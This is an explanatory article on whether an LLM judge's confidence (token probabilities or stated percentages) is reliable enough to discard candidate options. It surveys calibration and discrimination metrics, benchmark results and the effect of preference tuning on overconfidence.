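# Can a judge model's confidence be trusted when deciding which options to discard?

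## What does it mean to discard options on a judge's confidence?

Large language models generate text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step they assign a probability to every token that could come next. A judge model is a large language model that scores or compares outputs instead of producing them. Developers began to use language models as judges because human graders are expensive and older automatic metrics, which count the words an output shares with a reference text, work badly on open-ended tasks. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) surveys the practice and finds that judge models are also used well beyond evaluation, to label training data, pick documents for retrieval and choose between steps of reasoning. In those settings, a person may never read the verdict. It goes straight to a program, which often discards the options the judge rated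 worse.

Pruning means discarding an option so that no later step of the same run considers it. The option can be an answer, a plan, a branch of a search or a training example. Pruning saves computation, because every surviving option uses more of it. But it risks a false prune, which deletes an option that was the best one or could still have led to a correct result. One precaution is to prune only when the judge is confident, which helps only if the judge is more likely to be right when it is confident.

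### One verdict, two kinds of confidence

A pointwise judge reads one option and returns a score or a yes/no verdict. A pairwise judge reads two and returns the better one. The choice matters more than one might expect. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, ran GPT-5 both ways on 7,000 pairs of chatbot responses. When GPT-5 scored each response separately from 0 to 100, 59.8% of the pairs came out tied, largely because the model used only about twenty different scores. When it saw both responses at once, ties fell to 3.9%. Counting a tie as half right, agreement with the reference labels rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. (Some of the pairs were easy: 500 of them set a normal response against a deliberately unhelpful one.)

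A pairwise verdict is a judge's choice between two solutions to the same problem. For example, *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) uses a competition problem that asks how many ways the numbers 1 to 7 can be placed around a circle so that no two neighbours have a product above 20, counting rotations separately. Solution A leaves out the rotations and arrives at 8. Solution B multiplies by the seven positions and arrives at 56, which is correct. The judge's prompt contains the problem, both solutions and an instruction to reply with one letter, which in this case should be "B".

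Logit confidence comes from the step just before that letter appears. The model computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token, and the softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With only the two letters in play:

P(B) = exp(z_B) / (exp(z_A) + exp(z_B))

Suppose the judge's logits are 5.2 for "B" and 3.0 for "A". The difference of 2.2 gives P(B) = 0.90, so the judge picks B with a logit confidence of 90%. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026) read confidence from open-weight judges this way in *SCOPE*. This confidence can change when the two solutions swap places in the prompt, a problem known as position bias.

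Verbalized confidence is simpler to get. The prompt asks for a percentage as well as a letter, and the model writes something like "B, 95%". Because the percentage is also generated text, it need not match the probability the model assigns to the token "B". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's token probabilities can be accurate while its stated confidence is poor, or the other way round. An evaluation of a judge's confidence therefore has to specify which kind it measures.

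Developers often can't choose which kind of confidence to use. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) compared the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and found that only GPT models still return token probabilities. Claude models never did, and Google withdrew the feature with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Pointwise judges provide the same two signals. Hsiao has the judge answer True or False to a question, such as whether a summary is faithful to its source, then state its confidence from 0 to 100. G-Eval, an older method, has the judge give a rating and averages the possible ratings, weighted by their token probabilities, so a judge with 60% on "4" and 40% on "5" yields 4.4. This average is a finer score than a single rating, but it isn't the probability that a verdict is right. Many pipelines threshold a score alone and treat a high or low one as if it were confidence.

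### Where pipelines prune

In tree search, a model proposes several possible next steps towards a solution, then several continuations of each, while a second model (or the same one) scores the partial solutions. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) describes two common ways to use the scores. Beam search prunes the tree by keeping the N highest-scoring partial solutions and dropping the others. Greedy best-first search expands whichever partial solution currently scores highest but doesn't prune the rest, so it can still expand a low-scoring branch later. *PAC-CF* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes pruning as effectively irreversible within a run, because the search doesn't explore what lay beyond a removed branch unless it happens to generate that branch again.

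Knockout selection starts from complete answers. A model writes, say, eight candidate solutions, and a judge compares them in pairs and discards each loser until one remains after seven matches. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved in *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* that the chance of a wrong final answer shrinks towards zero as the numbers of candidates and repeated comparisons grow. Their proof assumes that, for every pair of one correct and one incorrect solution, the judge picks the correct solution more than half the time. They concede that requiring this for every pair is demanding. They also propose a league, in which the judge compares each candidate with several random opponents and the candidate with the best average record wins, so a single wrong verdict lowers a candidate's average without eliminating it.

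Guan and Du use a knockout tournament and find that the random pairing of candidates has little effect on their results, because most of their problems have several correct candidates among the eight. If one correct candidate is eliminated early, another can still win. A pipeline with only one good candidate has no replacement if that candidate is eliminated.

The third place where judges discard options is training data. Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026), in *FineInstructions*, convert web documents into question-and-answer pairs and keep those that a small judge model rates at least 4 out of 5. *LegalOne* (2026), which describes a family of models for legal reasoning, applies a stricter filter. It removes a sample if the overall score or any subscore is below 7 out of 10, so one harsh subscore is enough to remove an otherwise good example. *Probe to Act* (2026) uses Gemini 3 Pro to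 decide which recorded sessions of a web-browsing agent were successful enough to train on, and reports 83.0% agreement with functional tests of the outcome. The remaining 17% includes both failures that the judge kept and successes that it discarded. Only the discarded successes are false prunes, and the agreement rate doesn't show how many there were.

Agents that research a question on the web and write a report show why developers want to prune early. *Not Worth Another Token* (Kolukuluru, Ashok and colleagues, 2026) measured one such agent on 100 queries. It used about 375,000 tokens per report without added pruning, and about 212,000 when a language model pruned search results as they arrived. Applying the same kind of judge only just before the writing stage did not reduce token use (387,000 tokens), because the searches had already taken place. The savings therefore came from discarding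 options early, when there was the least evidence about where they would lead.

In the same experiment, the graded quality of the reports rose slightly with early pruning by the language model, from 57.8 to 59.7, but a score for covering the key points of the source documents without contradicting them fell from 70.2 to 49.7. The quality grader was also a language model, and it evidently did not penalize the omissions.

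### Ranking, escalating and deleting

A pipeline can do three things with a judge's output, and they make different demands on it.

Ranking puts options in order and leaves all of them available. Only the order matters, so a judge whose scores are all far too high still ranks perfectly if the scores are in the right sequence. But a developer can mistakenly check the order across all prompts when the choice is among responses to the same prompt. In Landesberg's main test, with four responses to each of 5,000 prompts, GPT-5's scores had a respectable correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores. Yet picking the response it scored highest captured only 21.0% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over a random pick. Much of the correlation came from prompts on which all four responses were good or all four were bad. Among responses to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27.

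Escalating sends doubtful cases to a stronger judge or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (2024) builds a cascade of this kind, in which estimated confidence determines which judge model to trust on each case. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, have the same use in mind: cheap models take the easy verdicts, and costlier models or human reviewers take the uncertain ones. Too little confidence wastes money here, while too much lets errors through. But the doubtful options themselves survive until somebody has had a better look. (Where no better judge exists, the system can abstain, which is the idea behind selective prediction.)

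Deleting an option also removes most of the evidence about whether the deletion was a mistake, because a pruned branch never reaches an answer that anyone could check. In their analysis of tree search, Qian and colleagues distinguish ranking from deletion, since a small gap between two scores may be enough to decide which branch to explore first but far too small to justify removing the other. If the judge's average scores can be off by some fixed amount, the gap has to be large enough to cover that error to justify deletion, and collecting more scores from the same judge does not reduce the error.

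### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its frequency of being right. Of the verdicts it gives at 80%, about 80% should be correct. In symbols, for every confidence level p:

P(verdict is right | confidence = p) = p

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. Take N verdicts with known right answers and sort them into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence. For each bin Bₘ, compute the share of right verdicts, acc(Bₘ), and the average confidence, conf(Bₘ). Then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

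ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

A perfectly calibrated judge has an ECE of 0. ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a wide bin can hide calibration errors because overconfident and underconfident verdicts inside it cancel out. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense raise the more serious problem that a model can push its ECE towards zero just by giving its overall accuracy as its confidence every time.

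The Brier score avoids that loophole. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. On average, a judge gets its best score only by reporting the true probabilities.

Neither number isolates discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

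AUROC = P(c_right > c_wrong) + ½ × P(c_right = c_wrong)

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Adding the same amount to every confidence leaves AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Radharapu and colleagues treat calibration and discrimination as separate tasks and caution that success at one does not imply success at the other.

### Two judges

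An invented example makes the difference concrete. Two judges each give 200 verdicts, and each is right on 150 of them.

The constant judge reports 75% confidence in every verdict. Its accuracy is also 75%, so its ECE is 0. But its confidence is the same whether it is right or wrong, so its AUROC is 0.5. Whatever confidence threshold a developer sets, they will either prune on all of its verdicts and be wrong a quarter of the time, or prune on none.

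The overconfident judge gives 99% confidence to 100 verdicts, of which 90 are right, and 90% confidence to the other 100, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.09 and 0.30, so the ECE is their average, 0.195. Of its 150 right verdicts, 90 (60%) have the higher confidence, compared with 10 of its 50 wrong ones (20%). A random right verdict therefore has higher confidence than a random wrong one with probability 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the two tie with probability 0.44. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70.

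The developer can use labelled verdicts to correct this judge's confidence, reading 99% as 90% and 90% as 60%. This removes the calibration error without changing the separation.

| | Constant judge | Overconfident judge | Overconfident judge, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence given | 75% | 99% or 90% | 90% or 60% |
| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.195 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.188 | 0.214 | 0.165 |
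| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Before recalibration, the constant judge does better on both ECE and the Brier score, even though a pruning rule can't use its confidence to tell one verdict from another. After recalibration, the developer can prune on the verdicts in the upper group, accepting that one in ten will be wrong, and keep both options in the remaining cases.

Something close to this happens with real judges. Badshah and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-70B as a judge on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two chatbot responses. They recorded both the judge's stated percentages and its token probabilities for the same verdicts, 80.2% of which were correct. The stated percentages had the lower ECE, 0.073 against 0.138. But their AUROC was 0.472, which means they separated correct verdicts from incorrect ones slightly worse than chance, while the token probabilities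 reached 0.735. A developer who chose by ECE would have picked the stated percentages.

### What pruning requires

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration, because it ignores whether confidence matches actual accuracy. For pruning, AUROC seems to matter more, because confidence has to rank right verdicts above wrong ones before anything else can help. Recalibrating can correct confidence that is consistently too high, but it can't separate right and wrong verdicts that have the same confidence.

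The judge's stated confidence also has to match its accuracy. Suppose a developer will tolerate 5% wrong deletions and sets the pipeline to prune at 95% confidence or above. With the overconfident judge, every 99% verdict passes and 10% of those deletions are wrong, twice the limit. Ranking alone would not reveal this. The developer needs labelled verdicts that resemble the ones the pipeline will encounter.

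Even a well-ranked, well-calibrated judge can fail if its errors fall systematically on the best options. Calibration is an average over many verdicts, so a judge can be right on 95% of comparisons and still make most of its mistakes on problems where the best option looks odd, such as a short correct proof next to a long and polished wrong one. Qian and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Starting from 4, 7, 8 and 8, their hypothetical judge gives average scores of 82 and 80 to two steps that lead nowhere, and 76 to the step that divides 8 by 8. A rule that keeps the top two would discard that last step, which is the only one that leads to a solution (7 − 1 = 6, and 6 × 4 = 24).

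Asking the judge again may not help, because averaging its scores removes random noise but not a consistent preference for the wrong kind of option. Qian and colleagues tested this on the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of points, using 50 points and averaging 16 independent scores for each candidate step. At what they call conflict frontiers, the step on the optimal tour still ranked only about fifth on average, and keeping the top four candidates deleted it 64.4% of the time. Those frontiers are a selected set, so the figure shows how bad a systematic error can get, not how common it is. Keeping six candidates instead of four lowered the deletion rate to 39.1% but left more branches to search.

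## How well does a judge's confidence match its accuracy?

Judge models are usually overconfident. The degree of overconfidence depends on the model, the difficulty of the comparison and the kind of confidence. The kind that looks better calibrated is often less useful for identifying which verdicts are wrong.

### Both signals on the same verdicts

The Llama-3.1-70B result on Chatbot Arena comes from a larger comparison by Badshah and colleagues, who also tested three sizes of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5 model. They sampled 2,000 pairs of responses from each of three benchmarks: Chatbot Arena, MT-Bench (which includes multi-turn conversations), and RewardBench (which tests reward models on pairs from many sources). They left out ties, showed the judge each pair in one random order, and counted a verdict as right if it matched the human choice.

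| Judge | Benchmark | Accuracy | ECE, logit | ECE, verbalized | AUROC, logit | AUROC, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | MT-Bench | 0.731 | 0.239 | 0.146 | 0.658 | 0.497 |
| | RewardBench | 0.757 | 0.210 | 0.128 | 0.727 | 0.496 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.751 | 0.218 | 0.129 | 0.709 | 0.477 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MT-Bench | 0.752 | 0.234 | 0.114 | 0.704 | 0.450 |
| | RewardBench | 0.850 | 0.140 | 0.090 | 0.739 | 0.502 |
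| | Chatbot Arena | 0.779 | 0.207 | 0.114 | 0.697 | 0.476 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | MT-Bench | 0.783 | 0.198 | 0.189 | 0.706 | 0.457 |
| | RewardBench | 0.881 | 0.107 | 0.213 | 0.799 | 0.477 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.781 | 0.201 | 0.201 | 0.732 | 0.483 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | MT-Bench | 0.755 | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.741 | 0.484 |
| | RewardBench | 0.866 | 0.092 | 0.059 | 0.752 | 0.485 |
| | Chatbot Arena | 0.802 | 0.138 | 0.073 | 0.735 | 0.472 |

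Verbalized confidence has a lower ECE than logit confidence in ten of the twelve rows and ties in another. But its AUROC is at most 0.502, while logit confidence has an AUROC of at least 0.658 in every row.

In the first row, verbalized confidence behaves much like the constant judge's in the earlier example. Qwen2.5-7B is right on 73.1% of the MT-Bench pairs. If it had given 88% confidence for every verdict, its ECE would be 0.149 and its AUROC 0.5, almost the same as the measured 0.146 and 0.497. The ECE is fairly low only because models tend to give confidence figures in the eighties and nineties, which happen to be not far above this judge's accuracy.

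Logit confidence is closer to the overconfident judge's. If Qwen2.5-7B was overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE of 0.239 means its logit confidence averaged about 97%. Even so, its right verdicts still tend to have higher logit confidence than its wrong ones.

That is much less of a problem for deletion, because developers can use labelled verdicts to correct it. A developer who raises the threshold on verbalized confidence will delete fewer options, but roughly 27% of the deletions will still be wrong.

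Logit confidence is also risky to rely on without labelled verdicts. Badshah and colleagues accepted every verdict with a logit confidence of at least 90%, which should keep errors below 10% if confidence matches accuracy. On MT-Bench, 90.7% of Qwen2.5-7B's verdicts passed and 25.1% of those were wrong, barely better than the 26.9% error rate with no threshold. For Llama-3.1-70B, 80.9% passed and 18.4% of those were wrong. Llama on RewardBench, at 9.4%, was the only one of the twelve combinations of judge and benchmark with an error rate under 10%.

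Older commercial judges show much the same pattern. *Trust or Escalate* tested GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of responses to open-ended instructions, and counted a verdict as correct if it matched the majority of several human annotators. Logit confidence and verbalized confidence both had an ECE of about 0.22, so neither was clearly better calibrated. Logit confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.642 against 0.550. The gap was wider on TL;DR, a set of paired summaries, at 0.731 against 0.548.

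Logit confidence doesn't always separate correct verdicts from incorrect ones, however. In the same experiments Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, was right on 61.8% of the AlpacaEval pairs, with an AUROC of 0.457 for logit confidence and 0.490 for verbalized confidence. Both are close to the 0.5 expected by chance, so no threshold on either signal would have helped much.

Panels of judges can fail in the same way. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, averaged the logit confidence of several judges and measured how well it predicted errors in their majority vote. With 17 judges on Chatbot Arena, the AUROC was 0.647, and keeping the more confident half of the votes cut the error rate from 34.3% to 24.1%. With five judges on LLMBar, which tests whether a judge can tell which response follows the instructions, the AUROC was 0.498, and the error rate was 38.1%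 in the more confident half, compared with 37.1% across all votes. Each LLMBar test used only 83 pairs, so the small increase means little, but there is no sign of a benefit.

### Why verbalized confidence often separates so little

One reason confidence can be a poor match for accuracy is that models use very few numbers. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models for confidence on the usual scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most frequent values made up 78% to 92% of its responses. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

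When a judge repeats the same confidence values, the resulting ties limit its AUROC. Suppose a judge states 95% for four-fifths of its right verdicts and four-fifths of its wrong ones. A random pair of one right and one wrong verdict then has a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 chance of being tied at 95%. Ties count half, so even if the judge ordered every other pair perfectly, its AUROC would be only 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68.

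Dai and Wang found that confidence rated from 0 to 20 tracked correctness more efficiently than confidence rated from 0 to 100, although the models still tended to give round numbers. A developer who changes the scale therefore needs to test the judge again.

Verbalized confidence can be useful even when it is inflated. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) asked a frontier model for the probability that it could resolve each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. The average was 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine of them, or 10.3%. Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. But its forecasts ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved about 5% of the conjectures to which it gave between 50% and 59%, and 37.5% of those to which it gave between 80% and 89%, so the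 forecasts could have helped to decide which problems to try first. However, the model was forecasting its own success, not judging somebody else's work, and nine successes are few.

*PRECISE* (2026) reports a favourable result for one judge. It used Claude 3 Sonnet, an older Anthropic model, to score whether documents were relevant to a search query. Nearly all the relevant documents scored at least 0.5, mostly between 0.8 and 1, and most of the irrelevant ones scored 0.4 or less. These results show discrimination, meaning that the scores separate relevant documents from irrelevant ones, although *PRECISE* calls this excellent calibration. Relevance is probably also easier to judge than which of two competent answers people will prefer.

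### JudgeBench and accuracy below one half

The highest published figures for overconfidence in judges come from Tian, Han and colleagues' *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). They tested 14 models on JudgeBench, a set of 350 response pairs covering knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. One response in each pair is objectively correct and the other is subtly wrong.

They measured each judge's verbalized confidence, its logit confidence, and the share of ten runs, with some randomness, that agreed with the majority verdict. OpenAI's GPT-4o had an accuracy of 49.71% and a verbalized ECE of 0.39. Its ECE was higher with logit confidence (0.45) and with repeated runs (0.47). The two strongest judges, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, were right on about 77% of the pairs and had verbalized ECEs of about 0.12. Mistral-Nemo had an accuracy of 20.29% and an ECE of 0.74.

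That last accuracy is strangely low, because a model that guessed on all 350 pairs would get about half of them right and almost never as few as 20%. Six of the 14 models scored below 50% when they stated their confidence. Tian and colleagues do not explain how they scored accuracy, so the reason for these low scores is unclear.

One scoring rule that would fit, though this is conjecture, is to present each pair in both orders and count the judge as right only if it picks the correct response both times. Guessing would then score 25%, and always picking the first response would score zero. This rule would also affect the ECE. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time in each order, independently, and gives each verdict 75% confidence. It would be perfectly calibrated on single verdicts, but it would be right in both orders only 56% of the time, so it would appear overconfident by 19 points.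 Until the scoring rule is known, the ECE values are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a pipeline would delete the wrong option.

The study doesn't report AUROC, but it does report accuracy for verdicts near the ends of the confidence scale. GPT-4.1 was right on 63% of all pairs. It placed 38% of its verdicts within ten points of either end of the scale (presumably nearly all of them at the top, since a judge rarely states 5% confidence in its own choice), and 83% of those were right. Widening the band to 15 points took in 74% of the verdicts and lowered the accuracy to 69%. So this model's stated confidence carries information about its accuracy, and moving the threshold by a few points makes a large difference. Mistral-Nemo put 89% of its verdicts within ten points of the ends and was right on 20% of them, the same as its overall accuracy.

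### Hard comparisons inflate confidence most

Weak judges have a larger ECE partly because confidence changes less than accuracy does. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect, in which people are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models for this effect in a preregistered study, meaning that they committed to the main analyses in advance.

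Across all the question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, but the gap varied widely between tasks. On a set of logic puzzles from the American law-school admission test, Llama-3.1-70B averaged 90% confidence and was right 38% of the time. On reading questions from the SAT, the college entrance exam, it averaged 86% confidence and was right 92% of the time.

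Tests differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues also built one whose difficulty they could adjust. A model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses the age at which the person will die, and states the probability that the guess is within a given number of years of the actual age. The true probability comes from official life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, while the true figure was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true figure was 92.0%.

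Models that reason at length before answering adjusted much better. For every 10 points of added difficulty, overconfidence grew by 1.7 points in the reasoning models and 7.3 points in ordinary chat models. Some of the reasoning models had evidently memorized the life tables, but the difference remained (2.0 points against 7.3) when Michael and colleagues kept only the answers that showed no sign of memorization. However, three of the five reasoning models had fewer than 50 such answers left.

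The judges in the table above fit the pattern. All four were less accurate and had a higher logit ECE on MT-Bench than on RewardBench. The benchmarks also differ in other ways, so this is weak evidence by itself.

Because of this effect, a confidence threshold can be safe on average but unsafe for hard comparisons. Suppose that verdicts at 95% confidence are right 98% of the time on easy pairs and 80% of the time on hard ones. If a developer tests the judge on a sample with nine easy pairs for every hard one, 96.2% of the verdicts at that confidence will be right. If half of the pipeline's real comparisons at that confidence are hard, only 89% will be right. Hard comparisons may well become more common as a run proceeds, because the pipeline discards the obviously bad candidates first and later rounds compare solutions that all look plausible.

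One of the tests resembled pointwise judging. The models read a question, a short passage and an answer, and stated the probability that the answer was correct. About half of the answers were deliberately false. OpenAI's o3 averaged 54%, close to the 52% of answers that were correct, and had an ECE of 0.02. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, with an ECE of 0.45. The prompt told each model that the answer was its own, which may have raised the stated probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite earlier work in which models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

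### Why studies disagree about the better signal

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) reported that models fine-tuned with human feedback were better calibrated when they stated their confidence than when researchers estimated it from the models' probabilities. Other researchers have since found the reverse, at least on less common questions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) shows that part of this disagreement comes from how researchers measure calibration.

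Some of the apparent disagreement between papers comes from their choice of metric. A paper that reports only ECE may name a different winner from one that reports only AUROC, even when both evaluate the same verdicts.

The other source of disagreement is the text that comes before the answer. A model's probability for a token depends on everything before it, so the same answer can have very different token probabilities in different prompts. Kim and Kang tested five open-weight models on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they computed its probability. The answer followed either the bare question or the prompt that had originally produced it, which asked for a best guess and a probability.

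The token probability averaged 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt. Its AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, while that of verbalized confidence stayed at 0.702. So on average, verbalized confidence ranked answers better than token probability when the bare question was used, but worse when the original prompt was used. The signal with the lower ECE also changed in 8 of the 20 combinations. The direction of the change depended on the model's accuracy, because the token probabilities were mostly too low after the bare question and were too high after the original prompt.

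This probably applies less to judges, because the answers in the main experiment were free text, while a pairwise verdict is a single letter, and developers normally read its probability in the prompt that produced it. When Kim and Kang gave the models multiple-choice questions to answer with a letter, changing the context moved the difference in AUROC by only 0.043 on average and never changed which signal was better. The judges in the table have AUROC gaps of 0.16 to 0.32, which are too large for an effect of that size to explain. However, the ECE comparison still changed substantially in one of the five models, so a developer who rewrites the judge's instructions should check the threshold again, even if the verdicts barely change.

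In a further experiment relevant to pointwise judges, Kim and Kang inserted answers from elsewhere and had the models state a probability for each. On average, the models gave correct reference answers only 0.056 more confidence than another model's plausible wrong answer to the same question. They gave both answers the same confidence in 46% of the pairs and gave the wrong answer more in 22%. On questions they had got wrong, they gave their own answer 0.044 more confidence than another model's wrong answer. This slight preference for their own mistakes is a concern for pipelines in which one model both writes the candidates and judges them.

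### When the judge reasons first

Many judges write out an analysis before their verdict. This often makes the verdict more accurate, but it can make logit confidence uninformative. If the analysis ends with "so Solution B is correct", the model will almost certainly output "B" next, because any other letter would contradict what it just wrote. The probability of "B" then measures how reliably the model copies its own conclusion, and gives little information about whether the decision was close.

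Michael and colleagues planned to compare the calibration of token probabilities with that of stated confidence, but most of their prompts asked for reasoning before the answer. They found that an answer named in the reasoning strongly biased the later token probabilities, so they moved the comparison to an appendix.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes the same obstacle in a judge with four possible verdicts, one of which means that the evidence conflicts. The paper aimed to use token probabilities to determine whether that verdict had been a serious candidate before the judge chose another. But the required output format put the reasoning before the verdict, so the choice was already made by the time the judge generated the verdict token. A low probability for the other verdicts at that token could not show that they had never been candidates.

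Asking for a single letter with no reasoning didn't solve the problem. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text, while the other three letters had log probabilities between −24 and −30. Even the most likely of these three had a probability of about 1 in 26 billion, which, taken at face value, would mean that the judge almost never makes mistakes.

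A long analysis doesn't always lead to extreme confidence, though. DeepSeek-R1 reasons at length before it answers, and in the JudgeBench study its logit confidence had an ECE of 0.068 at an accuracy of 78.3%. ECE is at least as large as the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so the model's average logit confidence was at most about 85%. Plotting a judge's confidence scores shows whether they cluster near 100%.

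Another way to measure confidence is to run the whole judgment several times and count how often the verdict changes. In the JudgeBench study, this gave worse calibration than stated confidence for several models. GPT-4.1 had an ECE of 0.35 with ten runs and 0.26 with stated confidence, at the same accuracy. Its runs mostly agreed, even when they were wrong.

### Getting the probabilities, and testing newer judges

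Anyone who runs an open-weight judge can read every token probability. Of the commercial families Hsiao compared, only GPT still offers token probabilities, and access can vary by model. Michael and colleagues could not obtain them from o3 and received them for only the five most likely tokens at each step from GPT-4o. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) mentions a limit of 20 tokens in one commercial service.

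Such a limit matters because a verdict can appear as several different tokens, such as "YES", "Yes" and "yes" with a space in front. *Auditing the Judge* handles this by adding up the probabilities q(v) of all the tokens that express each verdict:

P(YES) = Σ_yes q(v) / (Σ_yes q(v) + Σ_no q(v))

If the service returns none of the tokens for "no", the second sum is missing. Michael and colleagues set missing probabilities to zero in their multiple-choice tests, reasoning that they belonged to the least likely options anyway. This has little effect on an average. But a pruning rule relies on the highest confidence scores, and using zero for the missing sum gives every such verdict a score of exactly 100%, so the developer can't tell which of them are safer than others.

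Developers also can't rely on published figures for the newest models. Badshah and colleagues and JudgeBench tested judges from 2025 or earlier, and few tests seem to report both ECE and AUROC for judges from 2026. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) evaluates the stated confidence of recent models, but on multiple-choice questions that they answer themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine major model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The GPT-4 report had included some, but later releases did not. A developer who switches to a new judge will usually have to measure its confidence on labelled verdicts before letting it discard anything.

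## Does preference tuning make models overconfident?

The calibration results in the GPT-4 report are also the best-known evidence about what causes overconfidence. A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token of existing text. Developers then post-train it to answer questions and follow instructions. Post-training usually includes preference tuning, which trains the model to produce outputs that people prefer, or that a reward model trained on people's choices scores highly. The original preference tuning method for chatbots is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

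OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the model before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions from 57 subjects. OpenAI recorded the probability the model gave each letter, A to D, and compared it with how often that option was correct. The base model's ECE was 0.007, close to perfect, and rose to 0.074 after post-training. The two versions did about equally well on multiple-choice exams, so a loss of accuracy probably doesn't explain the change.

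The ECE of 0.074 covers all four options, including the three that the model rejects, so it can look milder than it is next to those of the judges in the previous section. Suppose a model gives its chosen option 95% and is right 80% of the time. The gap is 0.15 for the chosen option and an average of 0.05 for the other three, so the ECE over all four is 0.075. For a pruning rule that acts on the chosen option, the relevant error would be 0.15, twice the ECE. OpenAI didn't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether post-training also made GPT-4's right answers harder to tell from its wrong ones.

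*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a similar comparison on six open-weight models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. Post-training raised average accuracy on MMLU by 3.7 points, but also raised average ECE from 0.062 to 0.193. Adding the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, raised it to 0.220. ECE rose for all six models, but by very different amounts. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.057 to 0.109, and Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.421. Post-training combines several methods, so these figures don't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

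### How a small reward difference becomes near-certainty

There is a mathematical reason to expect preference tuning to inflate token probabilities. In RLHF, developers train a reward model on pairs of responses that people have compared. It gives each response y a score r(y), and the usual training method assumes that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one to the other:

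P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The developers then train the language model to produce responses with high scores. If this were the only goal, the model could drift into odd text that the reward model happens to overrate. The objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the model that tuning started from, called the reference model:

maximize Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

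Here π(y) is the tuned model's probability of response y, and π_ref(y) is the reference model's. The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart the two distributions are, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

To find the best π, take the derivative with respect to each π(y) and set it equal to a constant λ, which enforces the rule that probabilities add up to 1:

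r(y) − β log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) − β = λ

Solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z is the same for every response, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log(π(A) / π(B)) = log(π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B)) / β

The left side is the log-odds of A over B. Tuning shifts the log-odds by the reward difference divided by β. Since β is usually well below 1, dividing by it magnifies small reward differences.

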